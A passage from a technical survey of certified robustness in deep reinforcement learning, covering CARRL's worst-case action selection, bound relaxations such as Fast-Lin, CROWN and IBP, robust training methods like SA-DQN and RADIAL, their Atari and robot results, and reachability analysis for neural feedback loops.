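On a desktop processor, the cartpole network took 0.24 ms to choose an action without bounds and 0.68 ms with them. For pedestrian avoidance, the times were 0.30 ms and 1.85 ms, although the second varied a good deal. The times with bounds are for bounding all actions in parallel. The 2019 version bounded the 11 actions one at a time and took about 20 ms.

All of these are fast enough for a robot, but the networks are tiny. Fast-Lin's running time grows with the cube of the layer width, according to the operation count given earlier. Everett and colleagues expect the method to scale because they assume the running time grows only linearly with network size.

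### Over-caution and its causes

In every task, reward fell again once ε was too large. As ε grows, the pedestrian agent first leaves a wider gap, then "runs away" from the obstacle and never reaches its goal. The 2019 experiments show this above an ε of about 0.1, and the extended experiments show a large drop in reward above about 0.2. The strongest attack was 0.23 m, so the guarantee covered it only at values of ε where reward was already falling.

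Loose bounds are one possible cause, since the distance between Fast-Lin's two lines grows as each neuron's interval widens. Another is that the Q-network may give wrong values for states unlike any the agent met in training. A large perturbation set contains such states, and running away takes the agent to more of them. The agent can then choose a bad action even if the bounds on those values are correct.

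The third cause is the decision rule. If every action leads to a collision in some possible state, stopping or retreating may truly have the best worst case. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, and Lütjens and colleagues note that it would occur even with a perfectly learned Q-function. The rewards in this task favor freezing, because never arriving scores 0 and a collision scores −0.25.

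An experiment with the Atari game Pong helps separate these causes because it used no relaxed bounds. The network reads four screen frames of 84 × 84 pixels. The attacker moves the image of the ball down by up to 7 pixels, which makes an undefended agent place its paddle too low. CARRL undoes every possible shift up to an assumed limit, which produces eight images when the limit is 7 pixels. It then runs the network on each image and takes the lowest Q-value for each action.

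This gives the exact worst case over the listed images, so the agent takes the robust-optimal action. Over 50 games for each combination of attack and defence, the reward generally rose as the defence's limit increased to about the attacker's, then fell as it increased further. The agent can therefore be too cautious even when the bounds are exact.

Everett and colleagues present Pong as evidence that their framework extends to high-dimensional inputs. The experiment supports the decision rule, but not the use of Fast-Lin, in that setting. The method works because the defender knows that the attacker can only move one object in one direction. An ℓ∞ set would be a poor substitute because moving the ball turns some bright pixels dark and some dark ones bright, and a set that allowed every pixel to change that much would contain almost any picture.

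### Replacing Fast-Lin with tighter bounds

Everett and colleagues described connecting CROWN to CARRL as a minor change and left it for future work. *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2020) went further and combined CROWN with splitting of the input set. Its algorithm, GSG-CROWN, first runs the network on random states from the set to see how low the Q-values go. It then bounds the whole set with CROWN. While time remains, it takes the part of the set whose bound is furthest beyond the sampled values, cuts it in two and bounds each half. The lowest bound over all the parts is valid for the whole set, even if the search stops early.

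One cut is enough to correct Fast-Lin's choice in the worked network. Split the states at 0:

| States | Fast-Lin's bound, action 1 | Fast-Lin's bound, action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All (the lower of the two) | −0.5 | −1 |

Action 1 now has the higher bound. In each half, one of the two neurons is stable and the other has a narrower interval, so less error remains.

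GSG-CROWN also helped the pedestrian agent reach its goal faster. With an uncertainty of ±0.5 m in the other agent's position, CARRL with single-pass bounds took a wide detour and reached its goal in 9 seconds, while CARRL with GSG-CROWN took 7 seconds and still avoided a collision. The paper claims a 22% gain in navigation efficiency, which matches this one comparison and so is not an average over many runs. The comparison does show that loose bounds caused some of the over-caution at large ε.

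Measurements on other networks suggest that the splitting matters more than switching from Fast-Lin to CROWN. The table gives the error in the lower bounds, and the results in its last column use up to 100 bound calculations.

| Network | IBP | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Fast-Lin with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, one hidden layer | 1.50 | 0.278 | 0.215 | 0.0039 |
| 2 inputs, many hidden layers | 169 | 2.32 | 0.896 | 0.00009 |
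| 4 inputs, one hidden layer | 31.1 | 6.18 | 4.51 | 0.744 |

CROWN reduced Fast-Lin's error by 23% to 61%. Splitting the input ranges reduced it by a factor of 70 or more with two inputs, but by a factor of only about 8 with four. Halving each of n uncertain inputs gives 2ⁿ parts, so splitting suits a robot that is unsure of one other agent's position much better than one that works from camera images. Everett (2021) writes in *Neural Network Verification in Control* that uncertainty in many dimensions will probably require fundamentally different techniques.

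Splitting also takes time that a moving robot may not have. Each bound calculation took 1.85 ms in the pedestrian experiments, so running 100 in sequence would take almost 0.2 seconds, and the agent would move nearly 20 cm in that time.

### What the guarantee assumes

CARRL assumes that training has made the network's outputs equal to the optimal Q-values. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that this will not be exactly true. If every output is within α of the true Q-value, they suggest lowering each lower bound by α and raising each upper bound by α. This never changes the chosen action, because all the lower bounds fall by the same amount, but it adds 2α to the certificate. In practice nobody knows α, and it is probably largest in the unfamiliar states that a large ε includes.

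The attack in the experiments was designed against the undefended agent. It finds the worst action in the true state and uses the network's gradient to choose the direction in which to change each input so that this action looks best. It then changes every input it may alter by the full limit. This single gradient step is weaker than the repeated steps of projected gradient descent, and it doesn't account for CARRL's decision rule.

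An attacker who knew the rule could instead look for observations at which the lower bounds rank a bad action first. The certificate would still hold, because it covers every true state within ε of the observation, however the attacker chose it, but the rewards might fall again. CARRL brought the reward back from 105 to 200 under an attack designed for another agent, and the published experiments do not include an attack designed for CARRL.

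The results also depend on the choice of ε. In the experiments, the best value tracked the attacker's limit closely and the size of random noise less closely, because an attacker uses its full limit while noise is usually below its maximum. A real agent rarely knows an attacker's limit. For a sensor whose errors follow a normal distribution, Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to twice the standard deviation, which covers the error in a single input about 95% of the time. With four independent inputs, all the errors stay within their limits only about 83% of the time.

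In his tutorial, Everett's open problems include adjusting ε during operation and accounting for states the agent did not explore in training. Another is handling continuous actions, because CARRL compares one bound per action, which works for 11 headings but not for a steering angle that can take any value.

### Other ways to use bounds on Q-values

Later research on certifying reinforcement learning has largely turned to smoothed agents, which add random noise to their own observations. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) traces this line of work. *CROP* (2021), an early example, averages each action's Q-value over many noisy copies of the observation. This average changes at a limited rate as the observation changes, so the gap between the two best actions gives a radius within which the agent's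 choice cannot change. The method does not need to bound ReLUs, so the network's depth does not loosen its certificates as it loosens Fast-Lin's. Its single-step certificate is closer to an image classifier's than to CARRL's, because it shows whether the agent's choice is stable but does not use worst cases to pick a different action.

Bounds on Q-values can also show which actions an attacker could make the agent choose. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) computes upper and lower bounds with IBP and flags an action if its upper bound is higher than every action's lower bound. In the worked network, IBP gives action 2 an upper bound of 2.5 and action 1 a lower bound of 0. The test therefore flags action 2, even though no false observation could make the undefended agent choose it. Bounding Q₁ − Q₂ directly would rule out action 2, because even IBP gives a lower bound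 of 0.5 on this difference.

During training, the method learns a second set of Q-values by assuming that the agent will take the worst of the flagged actions at every later step. Unlike CARRL's Q-values, these account for an attacker's influence on future observations.

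## Training decision networks with guaranteed bounds

CARRL changes only how the agent picks an action and leaves the Q-network as it is. Bounds can also be used during training, to make the network's choices easier to certify and harder to change by altering its observations.

A Q-network learns from recorded steps, each with a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the temporal-difference loss:

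[r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]²

Bounds from IBP, Fast-Lin and CROWN are differentiable, so the training loss can include a penalty that grows as the bound gets worse. Gradient descent can lower this penalty by making the network's choice more stable or by making its bounds tighter.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) found in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* that attacking an agent during training often made it perform much worse, although this method seems simpler and works for image classifiers. In the Atari game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a Q-network trained with half its frames under attack scored 10 without an attack and −21 with one. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, scored 174 after training under attack, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training.

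### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang and colleagues model the problem as a state-adversarial decision process. When the environment is in state s, an adversary ν shows the agent a state ν(s) from a permitted set B(s), and the agent chooses its action based on ν(s). The environment still transitions from the true state s. The adversary is stationary, meaning it always shows the same ν(s) for a given s.

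If the agent's policy is fixed, finding the worst adversary is an ordinary decision problem. The adversary's "actions" are the states it can show, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The agent's value under the worst adversary satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of E[r + γṼ(s′)], with the action drawn from π(·|ŝ)

Repeatedly applying this equation converges to the true worst-case values. It accounts for false observations at every later step, which CARRL's bound does not.

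Finding the best policy is harder, and Zhang and colleagues prove that one may not exist. Their counterexample has three states arranged in a circle and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving out of state 1 earns 1 point, as does staying in state 2 or state 3. Everything else earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary can show any state in place of any other.

| Policy | Value from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
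|---|---|---|---|
| Move in 1, stay in 2 and 3 (no adversary) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy with the worst adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Choose at random, 50:50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

An optimal policy would have to do at least as well as every other policy from every state. To match "always stay" from state 2, it must stay whatever state the adversary shows it, including state 1. But then it also stays when it really is in state 1, where it earns nothing and the random policy earns 50. So no policy is best from every state. Randomising can also help in this example, since no deterministic policy does at least as well as the random policy from all three states.

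This result covers only stationary policies, which choose from the current observation alone. An agent that could observe and remember its rewards would do much better here. It could stay once and, if it earned nothing, conclude that it was in state 1, move, and stay from then on. This strategy is worth 99 from state 1 and 100 from the others.

The result also depends on how far the adversary can distort observations. If the ordinary optimal policy picks the same action at s and at every state in B(s), false observations don't change its actions, so it keeps its full value, which no other policy can exceed. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) assumes that small perturbations leave the optimal action unchanged, and argues for minimising the largest temporal-difference error instead of the average one. The average can be low even when the Q-values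 are badly wrong at a few states, and an adversary can exploit those states.

### From the theory to the SA-DQN penalty

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on what the worst adversary can cost:

largest loss in value ≤ α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

D is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the policy chooses actions with the same probabilities in both states and 1 when the two sets of choices do not overlap. The constant α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest absolute reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, although no policy can lose more than 100. The theorem's bound is therefore informative only if D is below about 0.005. The theorem is mainly useful for showing that training should keep D small.

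SA-DQN applies this to a Q-network. An agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value is deterministic, so D is 0 if the top action stays the same and 1 if it changes. Gradient descent can't work with a quantity that jumps like this, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with a margin. Let a* be the network's choice in the true state. The worst margin is

M(s) = max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)

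If M(s) is negative, no permitted observation changes the choice. The penalty is max(M(s), −c), where c is a small positive constant, so it stops encouraging a larger lead once a* leads by c everywhere in B(s).

Computing M(s) exactly is too slow. SA-DQN instead computes a guaranteed upper bound u(s, a) on the difference Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) for each rival action, and adds

κ · max( max over a ≠ a* of u(s, a), −c )

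to the temporal-difference loss, with κ between 0.005 and 0.02. The same numbers serve as a certificate, because if every u(s, a) is below zero, the agent's action at s cannot change.

The penalty can make Q-values less accurate, as the worked Q-network from earlier sections shows. In state 0 the network picks action 1, and the upper bound on Q₂ − Q₁ is −0.5 for states from −2 to 2, so the choice is already certified. If c is 1, the penalty still applies, and one easy way to remove it is to lower the constant in Q₂ from −0.5 to −1. If the old Q-values were right, the new ones understate the value of action 2 by 0.5 in every state.

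*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) criticises SA-DQN for this bias. It gives SA-DQN's required lead as 1 and shows that SA-DQN consistently overestimates Q-values during an episode of the game Freeway. This may not matter for an agent that only needs to rank its actions, but CARRL's certificates assume accurate Q-values.

#### Which relaxation each algorithm uses

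Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to PPO and DDPG, two algorithms for continuous actions such as joint torques. PPO learns a policy that draws each action from a normal distribution, while DDPG learns a deterministic policy.

| Algorithm | Quantity to keep small | Guaranteed bound | Alternative without a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | Rival's Q-value minus the chosen action's | IBP, then backward substitution | Projected gradient descent (PGD) |
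| SA-PPO | Squared change in the mean action, scaled by the variance | The same, mixed with plain IBP | Langevin dynamics |
| SA-DDPG | Distance the action moves | The same, mixed with plain IBP | Langevin dynamics |

All three use CROWN-IBP rather than Fast-Lin or full CROWN. They compute the hidden neurons' intervals with IBP and substitute backwards only from the output. This avoids the slowest part of CROWN, the separate backward pass for every hidden neuron, but IBP's wider intervals make the final bound looser. Zhang and colleagues computed all their bounds with the auto_LiRPA library. They rejected plain IBP because others had found training with it unstable.

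Langevin dynamics is gradient ascent with added random noise. SA-PPO and SA-DDPG need the noise because the search starts at ŝ = s, where the change in the action is zero, its minimum. SA-PPO's gradient is therefore zero there, and plain gradient ascent would never leave the starting point. Both PGD and Langevin dynamics find a bad observation but not necessarily the worst, so a small penalty does not prove that the worst observation would change the action only slightly.

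### RADIAL's overlap penalty

RADIAL, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, uses plain IBP. It computes a lower bound Q_l and an upper bound Q_u on each action's Q-value, and penalises overlap between the range of the action taken, a, and the range of each other action y:

Σ over y of G(s, y) · max( 0, Q_u(s, y) − Q_l(s, a) + ½G(s, y) )

G(s, y) is the amount by which Q(s, a) exceeds Q(s, y) in the unperturbed state, or zero if it doesn't. The penalty for overlap is weighted by G(s, y), so it is small when two actions have nearly equal values, because confusing them does the agent little harm. The required lead is half of G(s, y), so two actions whose values differ by 0.1 need a lead of 0.05 rather than 1.

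The size of this lead strongly affects the agent's score in some games. In RoadRunner, the agent scored 44,495 with the factor ½, 20,385 with ¼ and 4,870 with ¾. With ¾ its score was the same under every attack, and Oikarinen and colleagues think the agent had collapsed to some simple policy.

Bounding the two actions separately should bring back the dependency problem. In the worked network, IBP bounds Q₁ between 0 and 4 and Q₂ between −1.5 and 2.5. Since G is 0.5 in state 0, the overlap term is 2.5 − 0 + 0.25 = 2.75, even though action 1 is better in every possible state. Nearly all of this term comes from the neuron h₁, which adds the same amount to both Q-values.

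RADIAL avoids much of the problem by using a "dueling" network, which has one output for the value of the state and others for the advantage of each action. Only the advantages affect the choice of action, so RADIAL bounds only those. If h₁ becomes the state's value, the advantages are h₂, which ranges from 0 to 1, and −h₂ − 0.5, which ranges from −1.5 to −0.5. The gap between these ranges is at least the required lead, so the penalty is zero.

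The overlap penalty needs a separate output for each action, so it doesn't work for continuous actions. RADIAL-PPO instead minimises an upper bound on PPO's loss. In effect, it raises the guaranteed minimum probability of actions that turned out well and lowers the maximum probability of those that turned out badly.

SA-DQN and RADIAL penalise the effect a false observation could have at one step. WocaR-RL, the method in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, adds the estimate of long-run worst-case value described in the previous section. It trains this estimate alongside the policy from the same recorded steps, so it needs no extra experience. WocaR-RL has versions for DQN and PPO.

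### Results on Atari games

Zhang and colleagues trained SA-DQN on four Atari games with ε = 1/255, so the adversary could change every pixel by one brightness level. They trained one version with guaranteed bounds and one with PGD. The attack scores below are for a 10-step PGD attack on each frame. A time step counts as certified if the bounds prove that no permitted change alters the action.

| Game | PGD version: no attack | Attack | Certified steps | Bounds version: no attack | Attack | Certified steps |
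|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0% | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 23.7 | 0% | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,245 | 1,006 | 0% | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 34,032 | 20,402 | 0% | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

In Pong, the agents trained with bounds and with PGD both play perfectly under attack, but the verifier can certify every step only for the agent trained with bounds. It certifies no steps for the PGD agent, which may be just as robust, since its 0% certification rate could come entirely from loose bounds. In the other three games, the agent trained with bounds also did better under attack. Training with bounds took about 50 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 15 for an ordinary DQN, and lowered the score in Freeway.

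Oikarinen and colleagues later compared SA-DQN, RADIAL and an ordinary DQN. The two robust agents were trained with perturbations of up to 1/255, so the attack at 5/255 was five times larger than those used in training.

| Game | Agent | No attack | Attack, 1/255 | Attack, 5/255 | Certified at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −20.9 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.8 | 100% |
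| | RADIAL | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 89.4% |
| Freeway | DQN | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 27.7 | 100% |
| | RADIAL | 33.2 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 99.8% |
| BankHeist | DQN | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,130 | 97.6% |
| | RADIAL | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,183 | 98.1% |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 3,350 | 60.2% |
| | RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 23,820 | 99.4% |

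RADIAL matched or beat SA-DQN under every attack in the table. It also trained in 17 hours, compared with 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware.

#### What a certified action rate leaves out

An agent can have a high certified rate and still play badly. An agent that ignores the screen would have a rate of 100%, because nothing on the screen could change its action. An alternative version of RADIAL may have come close to this in Freeway, where it scored 21.75 with no attack and under every attack, with 100% of its steps certified. An ordinary DQN scored about 34. These penalties protect the action the agent has picked, whether or not it is a good one, whereas an image classifier is trained towards a correct label.

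A higher certified rate at one ε does not ensure better performance at a larger one. In Pong, SA-DQN had a higher certified rate than RADIAL at ε = 1/255, but at 5/255 it lost almost every point while RADIAL still played perfectly.

Even a few uncertified steps can matter, because one wrong action may change the rest of the game. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this by having the agent take, at each step, the action it rated worst among those the bounds could not rule out. In RoadRunner, SA-DQN scored 0 on this test and RADIAL scored 45,770. SA-DQN had scored 44,300 under the PGD attack. The bounds may have been too loose to rule out some actions that no real attack could cause, so SA-DQN's true worst-case score could be well above 0. But it is probably below 44,300, because the PGD attack tries only to change the action, not to cause a harmful one.

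An agent trained with A3C, another standard algorithm, gives a further reason not to rely on that attack. Without any robust training, it scored a perfect 21 in Pong under attacks of 1/255 and 3/255, but none of its steps were certified, and it scored −21 in the test that picks the worst remaining action. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that its network's pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch, hide many small changes. The architecture of ordinary DQNs may therefore partly explain their collapse.

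### Results on simulated robots and new game levels

With continuous actions, the benefit of the guaranteed bounds was less clear. Zhang and colleagues trained three simulated robots to move forward and attacked each in five ways. The table gives the average reward without an attack and under the most damaging one, with ε measured on normalised inputs.

| Robot | ε | PPO | PPO, attacked | SA-PPO with bounds | Attacked | SA-PPO with Langevin dynamics | Attacked |
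|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 734 | 3,704 | 1,224 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 914 | 4,487 | 2,076 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 884 | 6,401 | 4,690 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

Both versions of SA-PPO were much more robust than ordinary PPO, but the version trained without guaranteed bounds did better under attack on all three robots. With SA-DDPG, the version trained with bounds did better on two of five tasks. One was an inverted pendulum, where it kept its full reward of 1,000 while the other version dropped to 423.

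The bounds add a certificate, though a weaker one than for a Q-network. A continuous action nearly always changes a little when the observation does, so the certificate only limits the size of the change. For ordinary DDPG, the guaranteed range of each action was close to 2, the full width of the scale, which made it uninformative. Robust training made the bounds on this change a few times smaller.

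RADIAL-PPO scored higher than SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d at every attack strength that Oikarinen and colleagues tried. On Walker2d at ε = 0.075, RADIAL-PPO's reward fell from 5,252 to 4,475, while SA-PPO's fell from 3,776 to 3,264. These figures come from the "maximal action difference" attack, which changes the action as much as it can, whether or not the new action is harmful. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Hopper, this attack lowered the reward of SA-PPO with bounds to 3,443, while an attack that also used a learned estimate of each action's value lowered it to 1,224. RADIAL-PPO's scores under the maximal action difference attack are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in the worst case.

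Oikarinen and colleagues also trained RADIAL-PPO on ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels. The agents learned on 200 levels and then played new ones. On new levels of Fruitbot, ordinary PPO scored 26.1 without an attack and 8.5 under an attack of 5/255, while RADIAL-PPO scored 26.1 without the attack and 25.8 under it. In Jumper, however, RADIAL-PPO scored lower than PPO without an attack, with 6.6 compared to 8.7 on the training levels and 3.9 compared to 4.2 on new ones.

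### Why looser bounds can train better networks

In image classification, training with IBP has often produced higher certified accuracy than training with tighter relaxations. This is known as the paradox of certified training, because tighter bounds estimate the worst case more accurately and so would be expected to train better networks.

This is partly because training with IBP's bound in the loss leads to weights for which that bound is tight. CROWN can be looser than IBP on such networks.

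*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović et al., 2022) points to two other properties of a relaxation that affect training: whether its bound changes continuously with the weights, and how sensitive the bound is to them. A single neuron with output ReLU(x + b), where x is between −1 and 1 and b is trainable, shows both. For any b between −1 and 1, the neuron's true minimum output is 0.

| Method | Lower bound for b between −1 and 1 | At b = −0.01 | At b = 0.01 |
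|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast-Lin | (b² − 1)/2 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| CROWN | 0 if b < 0, otherwise b − 1 | 0 | −0.99 |

CROWN's bound drops by 1 as b rises past zero, because its lower slope switches from 0 to 1. Just below zero, the gradient is zero, so it doesn't reflect the coming drop. Just above zero, the gradient points toward raising b, but b would have to reach 1 to recover the loss, while lowering it slightly to below zero would recover the loss immediately.

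Fast-Lin has no such jump, so discontinuity can't explain all of its difficulties. But its bound is more curved than IBP's as the weights change. In a deep network, Fast-Lin multiplies slopes u/(u − l) from many layers, and each slope depends on all the weights before it, so the gradient at the current weights may be a poor guide to how the bound changes a short distance away.

The evidence from reinforcement learning is thinner. Oikarinen and colleagues trained RADIAL with IBP and again with the tighter CROWN-IBP:

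| Game | IBP: no attack | IBP: attack, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP: no attack | CROWN-IBP: attack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.2 | 33.4 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| BankHeist | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,338 | 1,338 |
| RoadRunner | 44,495 | 44,445 | 35,240 | 34,160 |

Only RoadRunner shows a large difference, and there the looser bounds did better. But when SA-DQN was trained with IBP instead of CROWN-IBP, it scored 0 in BankHeist even without an attack, though it still learned Pong. A plausible reason is that SA-DQN's loss requires the chosen action to beat every other action by the same margin, so loose bounds produce a large penalty even where two actions are almost equally good, whereas RADIAL gives such pairs little weight. Whether IBP is good enough for training therefore seems to depend on the loss as well as the bounds.

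### Korkmaz's objection

All of these methods train against small, independent changes to each input. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) argues that agents trained this way can be less robust to simpler image changes than ordinarily trained agents. Korkmaz tested SA-DQN, RADIAL and an ordinary Q-network on BankHeist and Pong. The table shows the share of its score each agent lost, where 100% means a fall to the game's minimum.

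| Change | BankHeist: SA-DQN | RADIAL | Ordinary | Pong: SA-DQN | RADIAL | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 88.1% | 95.9% | 97.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Compression artefacts | 96.0% | 100% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 96.2% |
| Blur | 0.3% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 80.5% | 90.1% | 100% |
| Rotation (1.4° or 3°) | 100% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |

These figures don't support the claim that robust training makes agents do worse. Nearly every agent fails under nearly every change, and the one large difference favours SA-DQN, which blur barely affects in BankHeist. But Korkmaz used the same settings that had already made ordinary agents fail, so a robust agent could not have done much worse.

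Varying the size of each change gives the stronger evidence. Raising the brightness by between 3.1 and 20 made an adversarially trained agent's performance collapse almost completely but barely affected the ordinary agent. Korkmaz reports the same pattern across a wide range of settings. The proposed explanation is that adversarial perturbations mostly add fine detail to an image, so training against them leaves an agent more exposed to broad changes such as brightness. That would fit SA-DQN's resistance to blur but not its collapse under compression artefacts, since both act on fine detail.

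Such changes lie outside the certified set, so none of Korkmaz's results contradicts a proof. A bound of ε = 1/255 covers a one-step change in brightness but not a change of 3.1 steps, and even a slight rotation can turn a dark pixel at the edge of an object bright. Oikarinen and colleagues themselves warn that words such as "certified defense" can mislead people who do not know how narrow the guarantee is.

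The reply does not address the claim that training for the certificate made the agent worse elsewhere. Also, not all the changes are far outside the range tested. If Korkmaz's brightness values use the usual 0 to 255 scale, as their size suggests, a uniform shift of 3.1 is well within an attack limit of 5/255. SA-DQN collapsed in Pong under a PGD attack with that limit, which fits Korkmaz's finding. In BankHeist, however, SA-DQN and RADIAL both kept most of their score. If a uniform shift of 3.1 makes them fail there too, PGD missed a very simple attack.

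Korkmaz's experiments show that robust training can have this drawback, but two games are too few to show that it usually does. The drawback seems smaller when the natural change is a new game level. In the ProcGen tests, RADIAL-PPO did about as well as ordinary PPO on new levels of Fruitbot and only slightly worse on new levels of Jumper.

The certified set can also include changes in brightness and contrast. Korkmaz changes each pixel p to αp + β, where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. For a given image this is linear in α and β, so a verifier can treat α and β as the uncertain inputs and add one linear layer in front of the network. The penalties used by SA-DQN and RADIAL would apply unchanged, and with only two inputs, it is practical to split their ranges into smaller ones. Oikarinen and colleagues list training against changes in brightness and contrast as future work. Rotation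 is harder because it moves pixels, and the new image is not a linear function of the angle.

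## Guarantees over many steps of a decision process

The certificates that SA-DQN and RADIAL produce each cover a single decision. They add up to a guarantee for a whole episode in the special case where the environment is deterministic, the agent always starts from the same state, and a verifier certifies the agent's action at every step of an unattacked episode. No permitted change to the observations can then alter the first action, so the agent reaches the same second state. The same argument applies at each later step, so the total reward also stays the same.

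This argument fails if even one step is uncertified. If an attacker changes the action at that step, the agent can reach states that the original episode never visited and its certificates do not cover. Even if 99% of steps are certified, an episode of 1,000 steps has about ten that are not. With continuous actions, the small changes that a certificate permits can also add up. For example, a vehicle whose heading is off by 1° ends up 1.7 metres to the side after 100 metres.

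An action that stays the same under perturbation can also be a bad one. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, note that many networks trained to balance a pole on a cart earn a perfect score over a limited time but eventually lose control in a longer simulation.

A guarantee over many steps requires a model of how the environment responds to each action, and bounds propagated through the policy and that model together.

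### Why the policy and the dynamics need joint bounds

A system with one state variable x shows the difference. At each step, the policy π adds a correction to the state:

x′ = x + π(x)

π(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The policy computes −x, so the true next state is always 0. Suppose x starts between −1 and 1. The inputs to both ReLUs then range from −1 to 1, and Fast-Lin gives

−x − 0.5 ≤ π(x) ≤ −x + 0.5

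One option is to convert these bounds to numbers, which puts π(x) between −1.5 and 1.5. Adding the range of x gives a next state between −2.5 and 2.5. This range is too wide because the calculation treats the state and the action as independent, which is the dependency problem again. A next state of 2.5 would require x to be 1 in the dynamics and −1 in the policy.

The better way is to keep the bounds as functions of x and add x to them. The x terms cancel, which leaves a next state between −0.5 and 0.5. Using each result as the starting range for the next step gives:

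| Method | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | ±2 | ±4 | ±32 |
| Fast-Lin, numbers first | ±2.5 | ±6.25 | ±97.7 |
| CROWN's default slopes, joint | ±1 | ±1 | ±1 |
| Fast-Lin, joint | ±0.5 | ±0.25 | ±0.03 |
| True range | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With joint bounds, Fast-Lin's range halves at every step, while CROWN's never shrinks. Both intervals are symmetric, so CROWN's area rule sets the lower slope to 1, which bounds the next state between −0.5x − 0.5 and −0.5x + 0.5. These bounds span −1 to 1, the same range the step started with. A lower slope of 0 would also give this range. With slope a, the lower bound on the next state is −0.5 − |0.5 − a|, which is highest at a = 0.5, so slope optimisation would lead to the value Fast-Lin uses.

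CROWN's bound is twice as wide as Fast-Lin's after one step, a large enough difference to determine whether the calculation can prove that the state approaches 0. Splitting the range at 0 eliminates the error because both neurons are stable in each half.

### Reachable sets

The reachable set at step t is the set of all states the system can be in after t steps. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible, so verifiers compute a larger set that contains it. If none of these larger sets touches an obstacle and the last one lies inside the goal region, the system is guaranteed to reach the goal without hitting an obstacle.

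In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) compute such sets with a method called Reach-LP. CROWN first bounds each control between two linear functions of the observation. Reach-LP then substitutes these functions into a linear model of the system, choosing the upper or lower function by the sign of the control's effect on each state variable. This gives a linear bound on each state variable, and the closed form from backward substitution gives the bound's extreme value. These values form a box, which becomes the starting set for the next step.

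They tested it on a double integrator, a system with a position and a velocity in which the control sets the acceleration. The policy network has two hidden layers of five neurons each. In the table, an error of 0 means the computed box is no larger than the smallest box around the sampled states, and an error of 1 means it has twice the area of that smallest box.

| Method | Treatment of policy and dynamics | Seconds | Error |
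|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | Separate | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| IBP with splitting | Separate | 0.888 | 70,218 |
| Reach-LP | Joint | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, 16 parts | Joint | 0.263 | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | Joint | 42.6 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 parts | Joint | 670 | 12 |

Joint treatment reduced CROWN's error by a factor of about 400 without taking longer. Reach-SDP, an earlier method based on semidefinite programming, gives tighter bounds than Reach-LP on the same starting set but takes about 2,500 times as long. When the starting set is split into 16 parts, Reach-LP gives tighter bounds than the unsplit Reach-SDP and is still faster.

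These errors are still large for a network with ten hidden neurons. If the excess is spread evenly over the two dimensions, an error of 1,590 means the box is about 40 times too wide in each dimension, and an error of 34 means it is about six times too wide.

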